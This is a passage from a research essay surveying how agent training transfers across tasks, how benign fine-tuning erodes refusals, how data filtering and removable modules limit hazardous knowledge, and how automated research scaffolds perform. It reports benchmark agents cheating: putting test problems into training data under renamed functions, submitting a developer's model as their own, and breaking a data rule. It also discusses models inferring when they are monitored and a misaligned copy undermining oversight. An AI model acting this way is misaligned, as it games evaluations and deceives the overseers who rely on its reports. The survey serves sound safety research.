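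In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, web pages and command lines, but no software engineering. They first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it rose from 44.9% to 47.7%.

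On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained agent ran a formal test of its work in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It also repeated fewer lookups of information it had already seen and added far fewer lines of code. Training on office tasks had apparently taught it to keep track of the goal and check the result. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was about a third of the 17.5-point gain on office tasks held out of training, although points on such different tests are not really comparable. Mehta and colleagues ran the training only once, and they did not separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning or test whether the gains were statistically significant.

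The second experiment used reinforcement learning alone. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a very large open model, on 1,700 coding tasks. An attempt that broke any existing feature got zero reward. Otherwise, its reward was the fraction of the requested checks it passed. Partial credit helps on hard tasks. If rewards were all-or-nothing and each attempt had a 5% chance of success, eight attempts would all fail 66% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them because their rewards would be identical.

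The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on DeepSWE, which tests the ability to add original features to existing projects, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. On SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take hours and are unlike anything in the training data, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. The combined gain is too large to be explained by chance in which tasks the benchmarks include, but it also comes from a single training run.

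Before training, the model's median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, it was more careful about meeting every requirement and finding independent ways to check its work. In one task it had to write a decompression program with no reference program to test against, so it first wrote a compressor to generate test files. Mehta and colleagues describe what transferred as "a way of finishing work". They looked mainly at tasks the model had newly learned to solve, which would tend to make its new habits look more consistent than they are. Still, alignment researchers need the same habits when checking whether an experiment measures what it should.

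In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), agent training transferred better to fixing real software when the training tasks were more complex and the recorded attempts had more steps. Training on writing short programs transferred poorly and helped less than training on writing documentation for a whole project. Xiaomi claims in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) that reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding environments also improved performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning, but Xiaomi is describing its own product.

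Not all agent training spreads so widely. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions that it had to answer with a search tool. Both before and after training, the model could solve 84 of 100 mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. The searches were short, the model was small, and it could not use the tool on the mathematics problems.

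### Whether training creates ability

A trained model may succeed because it has learned something new or because it now does reliably what it used to do rarely. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. (This *k* has nothing to do with the spillover ratio.)

An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. The original model solves each problem 5% of the time. The trained model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

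| | One attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 99.9% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on the first try but can solve fewer problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised scores for a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then did better. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

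Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and does not add new ones. Training smaller models to imitate a stronger one did extend what they could solve.

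Zhai and colleagues reached a different conclusion for agents. Some of their questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 of 100, the model trained by imitation 73, and the model trained by reinforcement learning 81. Compared with the original, the reinforcement learning model gained five questions and lost one.

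That is weak evidence of new ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of at least five to one in favour of training would occur about 11% of the time. The original model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved questions already, since a model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement to a shift toward strategies the model already had. The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation is more convincing, since the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitation model did not, and the reverse happened only once.

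Stronger evidence for new ability comes from artificial puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages brought a model to 100% on a family of puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. But the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the limits of the original models as "largely unbreached". Both could be right if new strategies appear only when training takes a model through levels of difficulty in the right order.

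If training mostly reveals abilities a model already has, safety testers could estimate how dangerous alignment training might make a model by giving the original model many attempts at hazardous tasks before that training. But the weaker models that Greenblatt and Stastny would like to hand safety work to would need to show the missing skills at least occasionally before they are trained.

Revealing an ability can still matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. That reliability would also help an agent with a harmful goal. Alignment researchers would benefit from better first attempts too, because in conceptual work they have no automatic way to pick the one good answer out of 128 attempts.

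If training can create new abilities, developers have a better chance of giving a weaker model the skills that alignment research needs. But tests of the original model, however many attempts it was given, would no longer set an upper bound on how dangerous the trained model could be. The same is true of training a model to imitate a stronger one, whether or not reinforcement learning can create new abilities.

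### What to expect from alignment training

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a model on alignment research tasks and measured its general skills before and after, so predictions about such training are inferred from other fields.

Gains from reinforcement learning on long research tasks should spread the most. For example, an agent might spend hours trying to make a model less sycophantic and be rewarded for the measured improvement. It would have to plan experiments, debug code and notice false results, and habits of this kind carried over from office work to software. The August 2026 experiments with automated researchers included scored tasks like this, although nobody trained Claude on them.

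Gains from training a model to imitate short answers in a fixed format should spread the least to other skills. The Qwen judge outputs one digit, and the outcome predictor picks one of two ideas, so neither practises planning or using tools. Ren and colleagues' result without long reasoning is consistent with this, though the science score still rose by four points. Such training could instead damage other skills. Even if a judge's training barely changes its other skills, an agent's general skills could change a lot if developers used the judge's scores as rewards to train it.

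Imitation of long research transcripts probably ranks somewhere in between, and nearer the top for a strong model with good data. The ranking is awkward for supporters of targeting, because the training most likely to produce a capable alignment researcher is also most likely to improve everything else. It does not show whether *k* is above or below 1, since the alignment gain could be larger than the other gains, and none of the gains described here is in hazardous capability.

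Researchers could test this with the same two-copy comparison as for the outcome predictor, training one copy on alignment research tasks and the other on an equal number of ordinary machine-learning projects. Training on office tasks improved coding, so training on ordinary projects might improve alignment research about as much as training on alignment tasks does. If the two copies did equally well on alignment research they had never seen, the alignment tasks would have produced a better general agent but added nothing specific to alignment.

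## Whether harmless specialist training makes a model more dangerous

The transfer experiments measured performance in mathematics, coding and office work, and better scores there do not show how dangerous a model has become. Training can make a model more able to do harm, for instance by improving its search for flaws in software. It can also make a model more willing to do harm, so that it refuses fewer harmful requests or misbehaves without being asked. The spillover ratio *k* measures only ability, so an effort with a low *k* could still produce a less safe model.

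Restoring a model's willingness to refuse is easier than removing an ability. A company that runs the model on its own servers can train it to refuse again or screen the requests. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that jailbreaks and fine-tuning easily undo refusals, and that removing an ability from a base model is extremely difficult.

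### Alignment work that lies near a hazard

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that training on harmless material near a hazardous field can improve a model's performance on hazardous tasks in that field. How much this matters for alignment depends on which hazards are closely related to alignment work.

Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is probably the kind of alignment research closest to a dangerous skill. An agent that practises it should get better at defeating safeguards, which is the entire task of specialist models that draw out a specified behaviour. Testing whether an agent could escape its isolated computer or switch off a monitor requires some hacking skills. Empirical alignment research in general is close to AI development.

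Research on deception is different because most of it describes a hazard without giving the model any practice. A paper might explain how a model could recognise a test, or which signs of bad intent a monitor looks for. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Alignment Pretraining* that detailed discussions of how people monitor models' written reasoning could help a model infer when somebody is watching.

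Nearly all alignment research has little to do with biology. An alignment researcher may check whether a model reveals dangerous information, but seldom needs to know any virology.

This ordering rests on subject matter alone, not on tests of hazardous capability.

### Agents trained on harmless errands

The evidence on willingness is better. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate agents doing harmless work and then gave them harmful tasks. They trained three small open models to navigate websites, and trained the same three, plus GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to complete tasks by writing code.

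On the web, the harmful tasks included sharing files illegally. Hahm and colleagues give the results as percentages of 63 tasks, which convert to these counts:

| Model | Completed, before → after | Refused, before → after | Neither, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 39 | 20 → 5 | 28 → 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | 17 → 34 | 2 → 3 | 44 → 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 → 36 | 2 → 8 | 52 → 19 |

The table reflects changes in both willingness and ability to do harmful tasks, though Hahm and colleagues call the overall change misalignment. Qwen completed four times as many harmful tasks after training, even though it also refused more of them. Before training, it had seldom refused but had mostly failed, and training on harmless websites taught it how to succeed.

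After training, Llama refused fewer tasks and completed a larger share of the rest. It had completed 15 of the 43 tasks it did not refuse (35%), and this rose to 39 of 58 (67%). It would have completed about 20 tasks if only its refusals had changed (0.35 × 58), and about 29 if only its success rate had changed (0.67 × 43). So between 5 and 10 of the 24 extra tasks came from fewer refusals and the rest from greater skill, assuming the refused tasks were about as hard as the others.

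The coding agents showed a clearer drop in willingness to refuse. All five completed more harmful tasks after training and refused fewer. For Gemini, completions rose from 50% to 78% and refusals fell from 20% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini changed less, with completions rising from 30% to 42% and refusals falling from 40% to 37%.

The exact figures are not very stable. In the main results, the trained Llama web agent completed 62% of the harmful tasks and refused 8%, while in another comparison in the same paper it completed 76% and refused none. The direction of the effect is the same in both.

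The proposed remedy is to set the opening words of the agent's replies. Every refusal by the original Llama on the web tasks started with "I cannot", and training made such openings much less likely. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to start each reply with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. So they had a language model propose about 100 other openings, scored each by how many harmless tasks the agent completed and how many harmful ones it refused, and kept the best. They call this method Prefix Injection Guard (PING).

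PING raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, and lowered success on harmless tasks by less than two points. But the Llama coding agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks, and adding a separate model that screens requests raised this only to 39%. Gemini refused 70%, or 81% with the screening model. PING also leaves the new ability in place, so anyone who runs the model without the chosen opening gets the more capable and more compliant agent.

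An alignment agent trained on research transcripts would probably have the same problem, because nearly every transcript shows an agent doing what somebody asked. The remedy would also work badly for some alignment agents, such as a red-teaming agent that has to write attacks on request. An opening that makes it refuse harmful-looking tasks would stop it from doing its job, so its developer would have to rely more on controlling who can use it.

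### Bad examples that spread

Training a model on data with a narrow flaw can affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the models also behaved badly in ways that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues cite later work that produced it in realistic training. Tice and colleagues also tried adding texts about well-behaved AI to a model's early training, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment.

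Inoculation prompting, one of the defences that does work, gives the training examples an explicit context for the bad behaviour, such as an instruction that asks for it. The behaviour then spreads less. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant it is from unexplained bad examples, but learns only to follow the request when the behaviour was asked for.

Alignment researchers produce many examples of misconduct. They train models to sabotage code, flatter users and hide their goals, and their automated researchers sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Training these deliberately flawed models does not harm a separate assistant, but fine-tuning that assistant on raw experiment records would also train it on sabotage and cheating. Labelling these passages as examples of misconduct, or leaving them out, looks like an easy precaution.

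### What texts about AI teach an AI

Alignment writing also often describes AI systems that lie, seek power and resist shutdown. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. The first model got ordinary web text, and the second got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The third got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behaved badly. The fourth got ordinary text plus a similar share of synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well.

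The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own goals. Some scenarios came from articles and resembled situations described in the synthetic documents. The others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
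|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the larger effect, and it carried over to the textbook scenarios. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% does not show that the model had come to prefer misbehaviour.

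The results changed again after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training in following instructions and answering safely. The model trained on extra texts about misaligned AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text, possibly because early exposure made the bad behaviour easier to train away. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary-text model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples.

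This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to train a model on alignment papers, but timing matters. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of the first stage of training, the effects on the base model were larger. They also found ways of adding texts about misaligned AI whose effect lasted through the later training. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on an alignment corpus adds the texts even later than Tice and colleagues did.

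The same result suggests a remedy. A model given a final stage of one billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI, chose badly 15% of the time after the later training, compared with 13% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. Many of these documents show an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, so a developer could keep the technical discussion of deception and add examples of how an AI should respond to it. Training on these documents lowered average scores across seven general-ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Another option is to supply alignment papers through retrieval, which does not change the weights.

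Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-choice questions and ran each version only once. A model's choice in a one-paragraph scenario may be weak evidence of what it would do over a week of research with access to real computers.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

A developer can also approach the problem from the other side, by removing hazardous knowledge first and then making the model as good at alignment research as possible. In the invented example of usefulness and danger, suppose that removal lowers the danger of every model by *f*. Then:

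width = 4 + (1 − *k*)·*s* + *f*

With *s* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, targeting alone narrows the range from 4 to 3. A removal worth *f* = 1 restores it to 4. The developer no longer needs a low *k* if *f* is large enough.

The simplest method is data filtering, which takes the relevant documents out before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help with weapons, in two steps:

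1. A program searches every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This clears over 90% of documents very cheaply.
2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the second step and removed all the documents the word list caught, 8% to 9% of the total.

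O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered text and tested them on questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they had to exclude many questions that a model could guess. When the models had to evaluate each answer without the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no apparent net loss.

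The filtered models' ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, over ten times as much as earlier defences could resist. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, and their hazardous knowledge did not increase. Models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it quickly recovered it under the same fine-tuning. An alignment specialist built on a filtered model would therefore probably stay ignorant of biology, provided its training data contained none.

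Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when given a relevant abstract. Training a model to scramble its own processing of such text prevented this, but no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. An alignment agent usually has a search tool, so its developer would have to restrict what it can look up. A company that runs the model on its own servers can make use of this weakness by giving trusted biologists a database and withholding it from everyone else.

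Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical skill, this harmed biology skill less than removing documents did. The effect of filtering grew with model size. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

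### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters make mistakes, and a large model can learn from the few dangerous documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that tolerates such mistakes. It reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. Text labelled hazardous can change only the reserved weights. On clearly harmless text, the model trains with those weights switched off, so it learns to work without them. Uncertain text trains the whole network. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero.

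The method works because the uncertain text tends to sort itself. Once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured what still escapes into the rest of the network:

leakage = (hazardous text that would teach a normal model as much) / (hazardous text left without a label)

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish standing in for hazardous knowledge. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed Spanish from the model, it still knew about as much as a normal model learns from 965,000 tokens of Spanish, a leakage of about 0.7% (0.965 / 144). If they had used a filter instead, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text.

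They also removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology, as much as for a strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after training. But the model learned everything else more slowly, as if it had been trained with 5% to 6% less computing power.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of their network has a core and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp:

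output = core(*h*) + *m*₁·module₁(*h*) + … + *m*₄·module₄(*h*)

Here *h* is the input to the layer, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches give 16 combinations from a single training run, so a company could offer virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and nuclear physics knowledge to a power company. Filtering would need a separate model for each combination. The model's general performance was close to an ordinary model's, and the method gave results close to those of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights.

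A model can keep considerable ability in a subject after the module for it is removed. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, the model with a module removed still did as well on the missing subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Both studies mostly measured how well models predict text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous ability, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may be incomplete. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Alignment fine-tuning would come at that stage or after it.

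### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke, perhaps because a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, where adding good examples did much more than removing discussion of AI.

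Dangerous biology fits the description of precise knowledge fairly well, because the facts appear mostly in specialist papers and an alignment assistant can do its work without them. Hacking depends much more on general skill. An agent that breaks into a server has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it fails, write a script and work out why the script did not run. An agent that debugs an alignment experiment does much the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives strong coding ability as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, since it is valuable for legitimate work but also helps with cyberattacks.

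The cybersecurity module does not solve this problem. Roland and colleagues trained it on security research papers, while the core learned from ordinary code in every language except Lisp. Switching the module off removes much of what the model learned from the papers but leaves its programming ability. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Removing ordinary code as well would make the model useless for alignment engineering, and it might not be enough, since training on office work also improved agents' software skills.

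AI development overlaps with alignment research even more. A filter would have to remove papers on how to train models, and an automated alignment researcher needs those papers to train target models. So *f* may be large for biology and close to zero for the hazards that alignment training is most likely to increase.

A developer might want most copies of a model to know nothing about how companies test and monitor AI systems, and could confine that knowledge to a module that can be switched off. But the copies doing alignment research would need the module switched on, and they may also have access to the company's experiments and monitoring code. A misaligned copy among them would know how oversight works and might be able to undermine it.

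## Use of the same scaffolds for capability research

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model doesn't stop anyone from giving a research scaffold a new goal. In the August 2026 experiments on automated researchers, Claude agents trained small models to do better on tests of sycophancy, deception and other faults. Somebody could keep that scaffold and replace the safety tests with competition mathematics. Most of the loop would need little or no change:

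| Part of the loop | In the August system | What a capability team would change |
|---|---|---|
| Literature survey | Agents summarise published safety methods | The search terms |
| Briefing | Defines the failure, the baseline scores and the rules | Most of the text |
| Proposal | An agent ranks ideas and writes a mini-paper | Nothing |
| Code review | Monitors reject forbidden data and teachers | Perhaps the ban on learning from larger models |
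| Training run | About 30 minutes on one graphics processor | The time limit, if it can afford more |
| Scoring | Safety benchmarks, with a limit on lost capability | The benchmarks |
| Shared findings | Forum, leaderboard and stored code | Nothing |

The April 2026 system was even less specific to alignment, since its agents mostly used general tools for training models and sharing results. Wen and colleagues also found a way of sharing findings that any research team could use. Copying every finding onto each agent's own computer worked better than having agents query a database, because the agents came across results they would not have known to search for.

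The precautions against cheating are just as reusable. Capability teams want real gains as much as alignment teams do, so a scaffold that catches false gains would speed up their work too.

### Agents that train models for capability

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly this experiment. It gives an agent a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and asks the agent to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent has ten hours on one high-end graphics processor and access to the internet, but no starter code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. A language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the untrained model's score. Each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, is paired with each of seven benchmarks, for a total of 28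 tasks.

The overall score gives each benchmark a weight of 1 / (official score − untrained score). The official score belongs to the version that the model's own developer trained to follow instructions. With these weights, an agent's overall progress toward the official models equals the plain average of this fraction across the benchmarks:

closed fraction = (agent's score − untrained score) / (official score − untrained score)

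The August alignment system uses almost the same formula, with a perfect score in place of the official one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the study, the scores averaged over the four base models give these fractions:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
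| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The average is 36%, in line with the overall scores of 7.5% for the untrained models, 23.2% for the models that Opus 4.6 trained and 51.1% for the official models. The geometric mean that the August system uses would give 27%, because it penalises uneven results.

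Much of the gain came from learning to answer in the required form rather than from new knowledge. The untrained models scored 8.5% on GPQA, mainly because they failed to answer in that form. After training, they did about as well as guessing, which scores 25% because each question has four options. Putting worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the base models to 18.1% overall.

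Agents did better when a narrow skill was enough. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling (writing correct calls to software tools). Google's own version scored 67%, but Google was training a general assistant, while the agent had to improve only one score. The agent also used function-calling test data to train three of the four base models, so its best result is somewhat suspect, even though runs that the judge flagged did not count.

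Other agents cheated too. The judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one, the agent copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names. Kimi K2.5, an open model, submitted the official version of a model after its own attempts failed. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data, then did so about four and a half hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, though the judge flagged none of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall.

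By November 2026, several groups had built scaffolds for this benchmark. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), these scaffolds raised scores by adding structure. DataMaster keeps a tree of alternative ways to prepare data and a record of what worked. AutoTrainess provides explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests its own scaffold against AutoTrainess and similar systems, and against general coding agents that run newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8.

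These reports fit poorly with Wen and colleagues' impression that a fixed workflow made their agents worse. The choice of model may partly explain the difference, since *TrainExplorer* compares scaffolds running on the open model GLM-5.2, which may need more guidance than Claude. The tasks also differ, so this is only a guess.

RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of model-training tasks and records agents' attempts at them, so that developers can train the skill into a model's weights, where it is harder to contain than in a scaffold. Wen and colleagues suggest that the logs of automated alignment researchers, including all failed ideas, would make good training data for later ones. Capability researchers would have equal access to published logs.

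### A smaller open loop

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, built a much simpler loop called autoresearch. A coding agent changes the training code of a small language model, runs a short experiment and reads the result. It has no forum or literature survey.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. The same changes shortened training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. In a separate session of 10.5 hours, the agent improved the model's prediction score by 2.82%. The largest gain came from halving the amount of data in each training step. The agent also fixed an omission that skilled developers had missed for months.

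These gains are modest and come from small models, and the loop tunes the code to one machine. But a person would have found the search tedious, because 680 of the 700 experiments produced nothing useful.

### Why a scaffold can add a lot or nothing

The value of reusing an alignment scaffold depends on how much a scaffold adds, and the published figures vary enormously. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model under two scaffolds:

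| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

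Comparing models on different scaffolds can give a false picture of progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap and the change of scaffold for the other 37.

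METR (2026) found almost no difference between scaffolds when it measured time horizons in February. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own scaffold in 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the text allowance for Claude Code barely changed its result.

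Company scaffolds are designed for a person to check in from time to time, which may be why they had no advantage in fully automatic tests. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

Results like these depend heavily on the baseline scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they compared scaffolds with a single standard one, and that many would have looked far better compared with one that had no tools. ARC Prize's standard scaffold discards reasoning that Astra can use well, so keeping that reasoning helps Astra a great deal, whereas METR's plain loop apparently already gave the models what they needed.

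How well a scaffold suits the model also matters. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, a general open-source scaffold. The lower score is barely better than no training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in Claude Code (17.1%) and OpenCode (17.3%). Rank and colleagues appear to have run each of these two OpenCode configurations only once, but the 12-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is very large.

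An alignment scaffold that greatly improves on a bare model may do little for a capability team, because the team probably already has tools, memory and a way to run experiments.

### Figures from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

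IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the ratings. If these copies all tend to overrate Claude's part, the 26% figure is inflated. If Anthropic used the same method for February, the rise since then is probably more reliable than the 26% figure.

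Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up research by much. If those tasks had taken 26% of the total time, and Claude cut that to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Claude's share of the work is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

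The speed-up is difficult to measure directly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that surveys of this kind seldom get well-calibrated answers. It also criticises the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of the work.

Only the figures on computing power separate safety from other work. Mint reports that during one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven work. Measured by computing power, AI therefore drove about twice as large a share of safety work as of all AI research and development. For example, if AI-driven work used 20% of the total, AI-driven safety work would have used about 2.4% of the total, which is 40% of the 6% that went to safety.

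Anthropic's automated research thus leaned toward safety more than its other research did, though 88% of its computing power still went to other work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time but need less computing power than training a frontier model.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that have no automatic score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of credit for running the model on each. An author of each paper then reviewed what the agent wrote. One question was about the structure and control of a language model's personas, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it has seen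 before.

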